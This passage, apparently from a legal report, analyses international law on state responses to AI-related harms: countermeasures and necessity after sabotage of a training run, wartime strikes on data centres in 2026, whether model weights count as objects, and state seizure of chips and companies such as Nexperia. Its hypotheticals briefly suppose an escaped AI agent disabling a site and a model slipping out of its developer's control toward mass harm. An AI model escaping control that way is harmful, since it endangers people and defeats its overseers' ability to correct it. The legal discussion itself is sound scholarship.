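Nearly every suspension causes some lasting loss, so lost time alone does not make a measure unlawful. Publishing weights is different because B can never withdraw them from everyone who has copied them. Publication also gives A no reason to comply, since B has nothing left to restore. B would do better to threaten a pause that it can lift as soon as A pays.

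Secretly corrupting A's data is also hard to justify as a countermeasure because A cannot respond to pressure it has not noticed, so B could hardly claim that it aimed to make A comply. B may have a better argument if it reveals the corruption and offers to list the affected data, but A would have to trust B's list.

Most AI systems belong to companies, and countermeasures may harm those companies indirectly. The Commission accepts that a company may lose business or even go bankrupt when a state suspends a trade agreement. But B may not override rights that belong to the company itself. In 2008 another tribunal ruled on a claim by Corn Products, an American company, over Mexico's soft-drink tax. It held that NAFTA gave investors rights of their own, so a countermeasure against the United States could not excuse a breach of those rights. If an investor from A owns a data centre in B and B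 closes it, the investor may win compensation even if A sabotaged the run.

States that had no part in the sabotage keep their rights too. If A's model runs on servers in State C, B cannot use A's wrong to excuse breaching an obligation to C. This is a serious limit under a strict view of sovereignty, because B would violate C's sovereignty by entering those servers without permission.

### When there is no wrong to answer

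If B denies that sovereignty is a separate rule, it can suspend a treaty obligation as a countermeasure only if A's operation was a prohibited intervention or broke some other rule. Otherwise, B has no breach to respond to. Kurosaki sees the same problem for Britain.

Even if B adopts the strict view, it risks being wrong about the law as well as the facts, because a tribunal would ask whether A had broken international law, not whether B sincerely thought so.

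B has more freedom to respond if A is the state that denies there is a rule against violating sovereignty. If B briefly interrupted one of A's systems from a distance, without damage or coercion, A could hardly accuse B of breaking a rule that A says does not exist, though a court could still disagree with both governments.

### If B blames the wrong state

Suppose B pauses A's treaty-guaranteed access to an AI service, then learns that a private developer's escaped agent had disabled the site. If A was not responsible for the agent, B has broken the treaty without an excuse. B must restore access and repair A's loss, and if it refuses, A may take countermeasures of its own.

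The Czech Republic's 2024 position paper says that an injured state must assess the facts reasonably and establish attribution with sufficient certainty, but it does not excuse a state that does so and is still mistaken. The injured state can limit the damage from a mistake by choosing a response it can quickly reverse.

A state's defence may fail even if its accusation is correct. In the Corn Products case, the tribunal had no power to decide whether the United States had broken NAFTA, because the United States was not a party to the proceedings, so Mexico could not establish the earlier breach its defence required. B would face the same difficulty if a company from A sued it before an investment tribunal.

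### Whether allies may join in

If B lacks the skills to interrupt anything in A, it might ask a stronger ally to do it. Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025) say that unequal technical capacity makes such help appealing, but that states are divided over its legality. Estonia, which had suffered three weeks of attacks on government, financial and media websites in 2007, raised the issue in 2019.

Allies might help an injured state because it asks them to, or because the wrongdoer broke an obligation owed to all states, such as the ban on aggression. According to Delerue, 33 states had published views by June 2025 on how international law applies to cyber operations, but only 11 had discussed countermeasures by states that were not injured. Six of them clearly accept some form. Costa Rica accepts countermeasures on either ground. Estonia supports collective action without tying it to obligations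 owed to all states. Austria, Poland and Colombia accept countermeasures over such obligations, while Ireland accepts "third party or collective countermeasures" in limited circumstances. France and Canada consider countermeasures at the victim's request unlawful under current law, while New Zealand is open to them.

In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that even if Nicaragua had wrongly supported rebels in neighbouring countries, only those countries could take countermeasures, not the United States. The American response had also involved force, which countermeasures may not include. James Crawford, who guided the Commission's final work on state responsibility, suggested that the Court might have decided differently if the neighbours had asked for help.

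The Commission left the matter open in 2001 because there was little state practice and states often justified their actions in other ways. In 1998, for example, Britain stopped Yugoslav flights at once over the crisis in Kosovo, although an aviation agreement required a year's notice. It argued on "moral and political grounds" that President Milosevic had lost the right to notice, and did not justify the ban as a countermeasure.

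B's allies would therefore take a serious legal risk if they interrupted A's systems over the lost copies. Their case would be stronger if A had used force to destroy the chips, because every state has a legal interest in the ban on force. In either case they may impose their own lawful sanctions. They may also give B technical help, which Canada accepts as long as B decides how to respond. But an ally that knowingly helps B commit an unlawful act may share responsibility for it.

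### When necessity can excuse a response

Under Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state may plead necessity if breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community. A state also cannot plead necessity if the obligation excludes that plea or if the state contributed to the peril.

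A classic example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. After salvage attempts failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the leaking oil. Liberia had not wronged Britain, but the pollution threatened the British coast, and little of the ship was left to protect.

The plea of necessity could help B while an attack is under way. Suppose unknown agents are deleting hospital records in B from servers in State C, and C cannot stop them in time. B might disable the servers without first proving who sent the agents. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, a guide from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, explains that when non-state actors cause the danger, a state can invoke necessity without attributing their acts to another state. Germany says, in a passage reproduced by CCDCOE, that necessity may permit active counter-operations when the conditions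 for countermeasures and self-defence are not met. The Czech Republic and Sweden stress that such cases will be rare.

Necessity is of little use to B once the run has stopped and the copies are gone, because the plea allows a state to avert a danger, not to collect compensation. It would be relevant if the intruders were still in the company's network and about to destroy something vital.

### Whether A could plead necessity for the sabotage

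On day 60, A might argue that necessity excused its first act. Necessity requires no earlier wrong by B, so the plea could apply even if B's company was doing nothing unlawful. A's survival is an essential interest, and a model that gave B permanent military control over A would be a grave danger.

A would have much more trouble showing that the danger was imminent. In the Danube case, Hungary pleaded necessity for abandoning the dam, citing possible damage to water supplies and wildlife. The International Court of Justice accepted that a distant danger can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but found the harm Hungary feared too uncertain. The harm A fears from the unfinished model is uncertain too. The Court also found that Hungary had other ways to deal with the risks, and A has not yet tried its peaceful options.

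The sabotage must also not seriously impair B's essential interests. To justify the sabotage, A has to argue that the model would transform the military balance. If so, the model is also vital to B's defence, and destroying it would seriously impair those interests. Causing only a short delay would harm B less, but it would not remove the danger and so would not meet the test either.

The plea would be stronger if the danger also threatened B. Suppose A had solid evidence that the company was losing control of the model, that the model was about to cause mass deaths in both countries, and that B could not or would not intervene in time. B would then have no legitimate interest in letting the run continue, and briefly disabling the site might be the only way to prevent the harm. A might still have to compensate the company's home state for the damage, because Article 27 leaves that question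 open even when a plea of necessity succeeds.

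## Judging attacks on data centres in war

If State A and State B are at war, the main question is whether A may attack a particular data centre, rather than whether it may use force at all. The law of armed conflict governs this, and it binds both sides equally. Even if A started the war unlawfully, B may not bomb a purely civilian data centre in A.

The main text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain have joined it. Iran, Israel and the United States have not, but its basic rules on targets still bind them as customary law. Three campaigns in 2026 tested these rules. Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, Russia struck Ukraine's data centres, and Ukraine struck those of Russia's two leading AI developers.

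### The Amazon strikes and the targeting questions

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged, apparently by a drone that hit nearby. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that banks, payment firms and the ride-hailing company Careem had outages.

An attacker may aim only at military objectives. Under Article 52 of the Protocol, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, use or purpose, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Everything else is a civilian object. For data centres, the important words are "use" and "purpose" (intended future use).

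Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* finds the first condition fairly easy to meet. A data centre contributes effectively if it stores military intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI. But the data centre that was attacked must itself have been used in one of these ways. Amazon has a large cloud contract with the Pentagon, and the US military reportedly used Anthropic's Claude, which relies on Amazon's cloud, during the war. Neither fact shows that American forces used these sites. American rules generally require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on US bases. Commanders might still have used a Gulf site to run AI systems, because nearby machines respond faster, but there is no public evidence that they did.

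The advantage must also be definite, which means concrete and perceptible, though it need not be immediate. A data centre is therefore not a target merely because it once trained a military model. If the armed forces now run the model elsewhere, bombing the training site would not impair their use of it. The site would become a target again if it updated the model or ran part of it.

Backup copies reduce the advantage of attacking a data centre but do not necessarily remove it. If the enemy can read the same files from another site, the attacker gains only a short disruption. According to Just Security, that advantage is still definite, but so small that it can justify little harm to civilians. A precedent from 1999 supports judging a strike as part of the wider campaign. NATO bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade, killing between 10 and 17 people, and broadcasts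 resumed within hours. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal did not recommend an investigation, partly because the strike belonged to a wider attack on a communications network that had many backups.

In the Gulf, the backups worked only partly. Amazon divides each region into zones that should fail independently, but Abuwasel notes that two of the three zones in the Emirates failed together. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that Amazon concluded in September that it could not restore access to data held only at two of the damaged facilities. Most customers had resumed work from copies elsewhere. An attacker who hits several sites at once therefore gains more, but also does more harm to the civilians who share them.

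### What Iran knew before it struck

An attacker has to decide whether a target is military before attacking it. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's forces. If that was the real reason, Iran attacked the centres before establishing whether they were military targets, and meant to find out afterwards.

Attackers are rarely completely certain, and the law does not require them to be. The prevailing view, also stated in the US Defense Department's manual, is that an attacker must presume an object to be civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. How much doubt is acceptable depends on factors such as the value of the target and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong.

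Other Iranian statements gave a more conventional reason, that Amazon hosted AI systems the US military used for intelligence analysis and war simulations. Iran then extended this reasoning to whole companies. NDTV's *Amazon Centres To Banks, Iran's 'Target List' Of Tech Firms*, an opinion article, describes a March 11 list of offices, data centres and research facilities belonging to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Iran accused these companies of supplying the American and Israeli armed forces, which the article calls a documented fact in several cases. But a company's military contracts do not make its sales office in Dubai a lawful target.

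On April 1, Iran's Revolutionary Guards also told employees and nearby residents to keep away from such workplaces, according to Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* (2026). Attackers must often give such warnings, but a warning does not make a civilian building a lawful target.

Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the Amazon sites had no military use and were not almost certain to have one later. If the sites did have a military use, outsiders know too little to judge the remaining questions.

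### Proportionality and precautions

An attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects. This test depends on what the attacker could foresee, not on how the attack turned out.

The harm that counts is mainly death, injury and physical damage. If a strike cuts off a hospital's systems and patients die, those deaths count as long as the attacker could foresee them. Lawyers disagree about whether loss of function alone counts, but agree that inconvenience does not. Dubai residents' loss of access to their bank accounts would count only if it led to something like severe hunger. The rule therefore gives little weight to the most common effect of bombing a data centre, which is that many people lose a service for days.

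Even the serious effects are hard to foresee. Cloud companies rarely publish which customers use which building, and their security makes it hard for anyone else to find out. A hospital's records may be in the same data hall as a food-delivery app. Despite this uncertainty, the attacker must do what is feasible to find out what the building hosts.

The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as cutting military users off remotely or striking only the part of the building that serves them. If several targets offer a similar advantage, it must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. A separate military data centre would be a better choice than a commercial one that holds copies of the same files.

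The state whose forces use the building also has a duty to keep military work away from civilian systems as far as feasible. Just Security suggests refusing to use shared data centres at all, putting military machines in separate buildings, or at least keeping military data away from hospitals' and banks' records. South Korea built a separate centre for its defence data, and a North Korean cyberattack on that centre did not affect civilian services. Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained data centres. Israel argues that the large cloud companies offer computing power that state facilities cannot match. A state may have good reasons to share a building, but doing so puts the other tenants at risk. Even if the state fails to protect them, the attacker must still meet its own duties.

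### A building that serves soldiers and civilians

A data centre might use a tenth of its servers to run military software and the rest to serve shops and hospitals. If the military use makes the building a military objective, the law does not place it in a separate category for mixed use. States disagree about whether an attacker must still take damage to the civilian servers into account.

The United States and Israel treat a building as a single target if it cannot be attacked in part. A missile cannot destroy one row of servers and spare the next, so under this approach the attacker need not count the civilian servers as civilian damage. The attacker must still count harm to people inside, damage to neighbouring buildings, and deaths that follow from the loss of medical services.

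If the military uses a tenth of a data centre and civilian users such as shops and hospitals use the rest, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that an attacker must include harm to the civilian servers in the proportionality assessment and look for ways to spare them. Destroying those servers may still be proportionate if the military's tenth guides missiles, but would probably not be if it stores old files that have copies elsewhere.

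The American and Israeli view is simpler to apply, but under it every other tenant's property loses protection because of one military customer. This is a far bigger problem for a cloud data centre than for most buildings, because thousands of businesses may depend on it without knowing that soldiers use it too. The ICRC's view fits such buildings better. Attackers can follow it without knowing everyone who depends on the building, because they have to count only the harm they could reasonably expect.

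### The strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

Ukrainian drones hit a Yandex data centre in Sasovo, in Russia's Ryazan region, early on October 8, 2026. Yandex runs Russia's leading search engine and a cloud service. Within a week, drones also hit Yandex sites in Kaluga and Vladimir and a Sberbank data centre in Balakovo. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) also reports a strike on a server farm of the social network VKontakte.

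Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to develop its AI model, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia's Yandex says unclear whether data centre can be restored* (2026). The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* traces this to a company statement from 2021. Yandex would not say whether the strike damaged the machines. They use Nvidia A100 chips, which the Council on Foreign Relations expects Russia to have trouble replacing.

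The strikes had widespread effects on civilians, who had trouble sending emails, making payments and navigating. The sites hit in October made up roughly 11 percent of Russia's data centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), and full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex reported no injuries at Sasovo.

If the sites were military objectives, proportionality would probably not make the strikes unlawful. Most of the public disruption was inconvenience, and on the American view damage to civilian servers would not count in the proportionality assessment. On the ICRC's view it would, and Sasovo had tens of thousands of servers, so Ukraine would need a substantial military advantage to justify damaging them. It is harder to determine whether the sites were military objectives.

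UNN's *They struck our data centers, so we responded* (2026) quotes President Zelensky explaining the strike on Sasovo as an answer to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. He said he could not disclose all the details, and did not name a military use. According to a report on the Armenian site mitk.am (2026), the purpose was to disrupt military planning and communications. The report also cites Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of war, who says there may be grounds for treating a data centre as a military objective if the attacker knows that it stores military intelligence or powers military AI tools. Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, thinks the strikes probably broke the law.

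The public evidence does not establish that any of the Yandex sites was a military objective. Training a commercial language model does not contribute to military action, and slowing Russia's AI industry is not by itself a military advantage. Ukraine may have had intelligence it did not publish, and the law does not require it to show its evidence before an attack.

The data centre at Sasovo stands on the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defence industry, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. The plant might have been a lawful target. If Ukraine was aiming at the plant, it would have had to treat the data centre as a civilian object and weigh the damage to it. This is unlikely, however, because Zelensky presented the data centre as the target.

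Ukraine's case for the Balakovo strike is weaker. The Sberbank centre was still under construction, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026), and Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's biggest data centre* (2026) reports that its supercomputer was due to start work in 2027. Ukraine would therefore have to justify the strike by the centre's intended future use. The attack on the city killed one person and damaged homes. The site is also next to a nuclear power plant and a hydroelectric plant. Article 56 of the Protocol forbids attacks on military objectives near nuclear power stations or dams if the attack may release radiation or floodwater and cause severe civilian losses. Nobody reported such a release, but anyone planning a strike there had to consider the risk.

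### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centres

Russia had been attacking Ukrainian data centres for weeks before Sasovo. Unlike Zelensky, Russia's defence ministry named a military use for most of the targets. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) lists the ministry's claims that De Novo's data centre in Kyiv processed military intelligence, that New-Telco exchanged internet traffic for Ukraine's defence ministry, and that Vodafone and Omega Telecom sites gave the armed forces fast internet. In early October, Russia hit a data centre of the bank Ukrsibbank and said the centre stored intelligence.

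On November 22, the ministry announced more strikes, on the server rooms of MKM Telecom, an oil refinery and two electricity substations. *Russia Hits Oil Refining Facilities Deep Inside Ukraine With Geran Drones* (2026), by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, says the strikes were meant to disrupt Ukraine's military logistics and communications. Overnight into December 2, drones hit a data centre in Dnipro that the ministry said helped Ukraine's forces process satellite images.

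If these descriptions are true, several of the sites could be military objectives. But outsiders cannot check them, and "fast internet for the armed forces" could describe almost any large provider in a country at war. Russia would have to show that cutting off the military traffic through each site would give it a definite advantage, and weigh that advantage against the harm to civilians. Babel's *Zelensky on the attack on the data center in Russia* reports that the late-September strikes disrupted internet and mobile service in Kyiv and several regions and temporarily took television channels off the air.

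### Why retaliation is no defence

Zelensky said that Ukraine always responds in kind. According to mitk.am, an unnamed official familiar with the operation told the press that Ukraine wanted to show the Russians that two could play this game. Russia had called its own strikes a "forced digital detox", according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a 'forced digital detox'* (2026).

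A reprisal in war is an act that would normally break the law of armed conflict, done to make the enemy stop breaking it. It resembles a peacetime countermeasure, but Article 52 of the Protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects. This ban binds both Russia and Ukraine. Britain reserved the right to take some reprisals after serious and deliberate attacks on its own civilians, but neither Russia nor Ukraine made such a reservation.

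If the Yandex sites were military objectives, Ukraine did not need to invoke Russia's conduct, and a wish to retaliate would not make an otherwise lawful strike unlawful. If the sites were civilian, Russia's earlier attacks could not excuse the strikes, even if those attacks were unlawful. The same applies to Russia if it presents later strikes as retaliation for the Sasovo strike.

Talk of retaliation can still hurt the side that uses it. A court would want to know whether commanders had examined the military use of each site, and a president who justifies the target by citing what the enemy did suggests that they might not have. Similarly, calling a strike a "digital detox" suggests that the aim was to cut the public off, and a blow to civilian morale is not a military advantage. Ukraine had given a better explanation for an earlier drone strike on a data centre in Prymorsk. Its Unmanned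 Systems Forces said such attacks disrupted Russian command and logistics, according to Militarnyi's *Unmanned Systems Forces Strike Invaders' Data Center and Airbase* (2026).

Iran is not a party to the Protocol, and states disagree about whether customary law also bans every reprisal against civilian objects. Even where reprisals are allowed, they must be a last resort, follow a warning, be proportionate to the enemy's breach and target the state responsible for it. The Revolutionary Guards presented their threat of April 1 as a response to American and Israeli assassinations, but bombing a civilian data centre in the Emirates would punish a different state.

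### Whether data and weights are objects

The Moscow Times reports that Yandex said on November 10 it had restored access to about 97 percent of the affected cloud customers' data and that the rest was permanently lost. The ruined servers were plainly objects. The lost data counts as further damage only if data is an object too.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* records a majority view that data is not an "object" under the law of war, because nobody can see or touch it. Israel and Denmark take a similar view. The manual also records a minority view that the law should protect data civilians depend on, such as bank accounts and social security records. France and Norway extend protection to civilian data, and the ICRC argues that it would be strange for files to lose their protection merely because an office stopped using paper. But a broad rule could forbid deleting trivial civilian files during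 an operation that harmed nobody.

The dispute over whether data is an object matters more for AI models when an attack causes no physical damage. Suppose A and B are at war and A remotely deletes every copy of the company's half-trained weights but leaves the chips working. If data is an object, the weights of a civilian model are protected, while those of a model that guides B's missiles may be a lawful target. If it isn't, the rule against attacking civilian objects may not protect the weights.

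Some of the Tallinn lawyers would treat a computer system as damaged if its owner must reinstall data the system needs to work. Deleting the weights behind a chatbot that hospitals use could then be an attack on the hospitals' system. Deleting an unfinished model breaks no working service, so its weights would have less protection than those of a much cheaper model already in use.

Under either view, copying the weights is not an attack, because it leaves the originals intact. Data poisoning may be an attack if A can expect the hidden flaw to kill or injure people. A would then have to weigh the harm to everyone likely to use the model.

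### A civilian laboratory's next model

The company in B trains a general-purpose model that soldiers may later use to choose targets and accountants may use to prepare tax returns. Under the standard in Just Security, future military use can make a building a military objective only if that use is almost certain. The possibility that B's forces will find the model useful does not meet that standard.

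Weapons laboratories are easier to judge than data centres because their product has a military purpose from the start. British bombers attacked Peenemünde, where Germany was developing its V-2 rocket, in August 1943, and in 1956 the ICRC included centres for weapons research in a proposed list of military objectives. A general-purpose AI model acquires a military purpose only when somebody decides to use it for war, which may happen late or not at all.

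The United States takes a broader view of economic targets. Its military manual allows attacks on objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, and Americans have used this argument to justify attacking oil that finances a war. By the same reasoning, A might claim that the model is a lawful target because it will strengthen the economy that pays for B's army. Most states and scholars reject the argument because it could make nearly any large business a target.

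For the invented case, assume that A and B are at war on day 60:

| What A knows about the site | Is it a military objective? |
|---|---|
| B's forces use an earlier model that runs there to plan operations | Yes, because of its current use |
| B's forces have ordered the new model for their air defences and are preparing to install it | Probably, if A's evidence is solid |
| B's forces are customers, but nobody in A knows what they would do with the new model | No, A must treat the site as civilian |
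| The site trained a model that B's forces now run entirely elsewhere | No |
| The new model will earn B a great deal of money | No for most states; possibly for the United States |

If the site qualifies, A must still compare what it would gain with the harm it expects. If the company has a saved copy elsewhere, the bombing might delay B by only a few weeks. That delay could be valuable if B's forces urgently needed the model for an offensive, but it would justify much less harm if B planned to install the model the following year.

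The engineers remain civilians even if the building is a lawful target. They lose their protection from direct attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and the ICRC's 2009 guidance generally treats research and weapons design as too indirect to count. Some of the experts the ICRC consulted doubted whether this would hold for someone whose knowledge could decide a war, and mentioned the nuclear scientists of the Second World War. A government that expects superintelligence to be decisive would be tempted to make the same exception for AI researchers. The ICRC did not adopt that exception, so A may not target the engineers at home, and must count them in the proportionality assessment if it bombs the site while they are at work.

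## Judging the seizure of models, chips and AI companies by states

The chips in State A's port are the only part of the company's project that A can seize without crossing a border. A state can pass laws about people and things abroad, but it can enforce them there only if the other state agrees. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form" on another's territory unless some rule permits it.

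State A's parliament could vote to nationalise an AI company in State B, but nothing would change at the company's site because B's courts would ignore the law. If A sent officers to take the machines, even governments that doubt whether sovereignty is a separate rule for computer operations would object.

State A can sometimes reach assets abroad by giving orders to a business at home. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American cloud providers that receive a valid warrant must hand over the data it covers, even if they store it in another country. If a company from State B rented machines from a provider based in A, A could order the provider to copy the weights or end the service. B might object that this bypasses its sovereignty, and its law might forbid the provider from obeying.

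### Requisition, expropriation and milder measures

| Measure | What the state does | What the owner is left with |
|---|---|---|
| Requisition | Takes goods, or the use of them, for a public need, often for a limited time | A right to payment, and often to the return of the goods |
| Expropriation | Takes ownership for good, or leaves the owner with nothing of value | A claim to compensation |
| Forced management | Installs new managers or vetoes the company's decisions | The shares, but not control |
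| Forfeiture | Takes goods permanently because somebody broke the law with them | Usually nothing, unless an innocent owner can prove its claim |
| Blocking access | Forbids the company to ship a product or serve certain customers | The asset itself |

Governments usually take smuggled chips through forfeiture. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash from a network they accused of smuggling chips to China. A state owes no compensation for a genuine penalty, but the act must have been an offence when the owner committed it, so the state can't change its customs law after the chips arrive and then declare them contraband.

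The name a government gives a measure does not decide its legal character, so a requisition that lasts for years can amount to expropriation. A measure can also break local law without breaking international law. In 1968 the mayor of Palermo requisitioned a failing electronics factory owned by the American company Raytheon, and an Italian official annulled the requisition the following year. The International Court of Justice still ruled for Italy in 1989, because the factory had been heading for bankruptcy anyway and a breach of Italian law was not automatically a breach of Italy's treaty with the United States.

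### When a state may take a foreign investor's property

Under customary law and most investment treaties, a state may expropriate a foreign investor if it has a public purpose, does not discriminate, follows due process and pays compensation. Tribunals rarely question a government's stated purpose. They examine more closely whether the government singled out a company because of its owner's nationality, and whether the company could challenge the decision before an independent body.

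Compensation for a seized asset is normally its market value just before the seizure. A half-trained model has no market price. A tribunal could instead use the cost of the computing so far or the profits the company expected, but these could differ enormously.

A state owes compensation for only some of the rules that cost an investor money. Tribunals generally accept regulation that a state makes in good faith for a public purpose and applies equally to companies, as one did in 2016 when it rejected Philip Morris's claim over Uruguay's rules on cigarette packets. The investor has to show that it lost control of its property or nearly all of the property's value.

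An investor that wins usually gets money rather than its property. Tribunals can order a state to return what it took, but they seldom do. Under the main treaty on investment arbitration, other countries have to enforce only the monetary part of an award. A case commonly takes three to five years, and collecting the money can take much longer. Former shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos began their case in 2005 and won more than $50 billion in 2014, but Russia has refused to pay.

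Many treaties also let a state protect its essential security. Some treaties allow only measures that are "necessary", which a tribunal can check, while others allow whatever the state itself considers necessary, so a tribunal can examine little more than whether the state acted in good faith. In 2011 India cancelled a contract for satellite spectrum, citing the needs of its armed forces. One tribunal accepted this defence for the 60 percent of the spectrum that India had reserved for military needs, and held that India owed compensation for the rest. Another tribunal, hearing a German investor's claim about the same contract, rejected the defence entirely. If a government takes an AI company's chips for its army, a tribunal will therefore probably ask how many the army needed.

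### Whether copying weights is a taking

If A copies the company's weights, the company still has its model, so whether A has taken property depends on what else the company has lost.

The company's best argument is that its weights are valuable because nobody else has them. In a 1984 case about pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted to the government, the US Supreme Court held that disclosing trade secrets could be a taking of property if the government had promised confidentiality, because the right to exclude others is central to such property. That reasoning applies well to weights. Investment tribunals need not follow American constitutional law, but many treaties protect know-how.

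The law of expropriation applies best when state A copies a company's model weights and publishes them online. Rivals can then offer the same model, and the company may lose most of its income from it. If A keeps the copy inside a ministry, the company's sales may not change at all, and a tribunal would probably find no expropriation. If A gives the copy to its own developers, the case falls between these two, and the company would have to prove how much business it lost to them.

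An investment treaty would also protect only investments in A's territory. It might cover weights that the company keeps at its own data centre in A, but probably not weights that A copied from the site in B.

### Nexperia

Nexperia is an example of a government taking powers over a foreign-owned technology company. It is a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and electronics, not AI chips, and the Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2018. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law from 1952. This let him block or reverse company decisions while normal production continued, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn't Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov't Lifting Order* reports that Nexperia and its 30 entities worldwide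 could not change their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year.

The Dutch minister of economic affairs accused Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of moving equipment, money and know-how to a foreign entity that Zhang controlled outside the group. In the ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), the minister denied that the state had taken control and said it was acting as a supervisor that could stop harmful decisions.

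China responded on October 4 by requiring export licences for chips from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Those plants cut, package and test silicon wafers that come mainly from Germany and Britain, so customers in Europe soon ran short. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Honda had to stop making some cars. The Dutch minister called export controls without clear security grounds undesirable, but he did not call them unlawful in his letter. Both China and the Netherlands were regulating businesses on their own soil.

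China began granting exemptions after the American and Chinese presidents met in late October. The Dutch minister suspended his order on November 19, after 50 days. He called China's steps to restore supply a show of goodwill in the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). Nexperia must still tell him about transfers of equipment and know-how between its sites.

Wingtech did not get control back, because some of Nexperia's directors had started a separate case on October 1 in the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which can investigate how a company is run. The judges suspended Zhang, appointed a director with a casting vote and placed all but one of the shares under a temporary administrator. In February 2026 they ordered a full investigation and kept these measures in force. The court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*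 states that the owner still has its property and has lost only its majority of votes while the case lasts, and that the minister's order played no role.

Wingtech has prepared an arbitration against the Netherlands and puts the damage at more than $8 billion. The lawyer Onno Hennis doubts that it would recover the full sum. He points out in Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* that the bar for expropriation is high and that the losses may come from the court's measures, not the minister's order. The second point helps the Netherlands argue that the order didn't cause the losses, but it is a weaker defence against state responsibility, because courts are state organs too. The Netherlands would still have to show that the judges treated Wingtech fairly. It can argue that their measures are temporary and that Nexperia's own directors asked for them,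 but this argument weakens as the measures continue, and a forced sale would weaken it further.

Wingtech is also suing Nexperia and others in China for 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion). It relies on the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets companies challenge foreign measures they consider discriminatory, according to Techzine's *Wingtech sues Nexperia for €1 billion*. A Chinese court has frozen $300 million of Nexperia's assets. Nexperia replied that the freeze affects only shares in Chinese subsidiaries, which it has not controlled since October 2025.

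In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and its own former Chinese units in Amsterdam for about $2 billion, as Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports. On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the order has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The court-appointed officials will ask investors whether they want to buy a minority or majority stake, Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports.

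The Dutch measures preserved control of the headquarters and the European factories but not of the Chinese plants. A government that takes over an AI developer could similarly lose any data centres or engineers the developer has abroad.

### Timor-Leste v. Australia

Timor-Leste brought a case against Australia over a seizure of information. On December 3, 2013, Australian intelligence officers searched the Canberra office of Bernard Collaery, a lawyer for Timor-Leste, and took documents and electronic data. The two states were in arbitration over a treaty on oil and gas under the Timor Sea, and Timor-Leste accused Australia of spying on its negotiators. Australia had a warrant, was acting on its own territory and said it was protecting national security.

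Timor-Leste argued before the International Court of Justice that the papers were its property and that Australia could not lawfully seize them. In an interim order of March 2014, the Court accepted as plausible that a state has a right to negotiate and arbitrate without interference from the other side, including a right to confidential contact with its lawyers. It did not decide who owned the papers.

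The Court ordered Australia to keep the material and all copies under seal, to ensure that nobody used it to Timor-Leste's disadvantage while the case lasted, and not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. Australia's attorney general had already promised to restrict access to the material, but the Court found this insufficient because the promise still allowed the material to be used for national security. Australia returned the material in May 2015 and Timor-Leste withdrew the case the next month, so the Court never ruled on whether the seizure was lawful.

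A state has wide power over assets in its territory but still owes duties to other states. But if A seized the company's weights from a server in A, B would need a right of its own to challenge the seizure, comparable to the right to confidential legal advice. A company's trade secrets do not obviously give B such a right.

Sealing or returning seized files would also achieve less if the files were model weights. Australia's promise and the Court's seal were useful because officials had to read the documents to benefit from them. A could run a seized model for a week, use its answers to train another model and then return the files unchanged. Returning them would do little for the company, which probably has a copy already. A more useful order would require A to list and delete every copy, disclose who had used the model and stop using any system trained on its output. Records of computing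 use might help an inspector check that A had complied, but nobody could prove that A had not kept a copy on another machine.

### Blocking access to two Anthropic models

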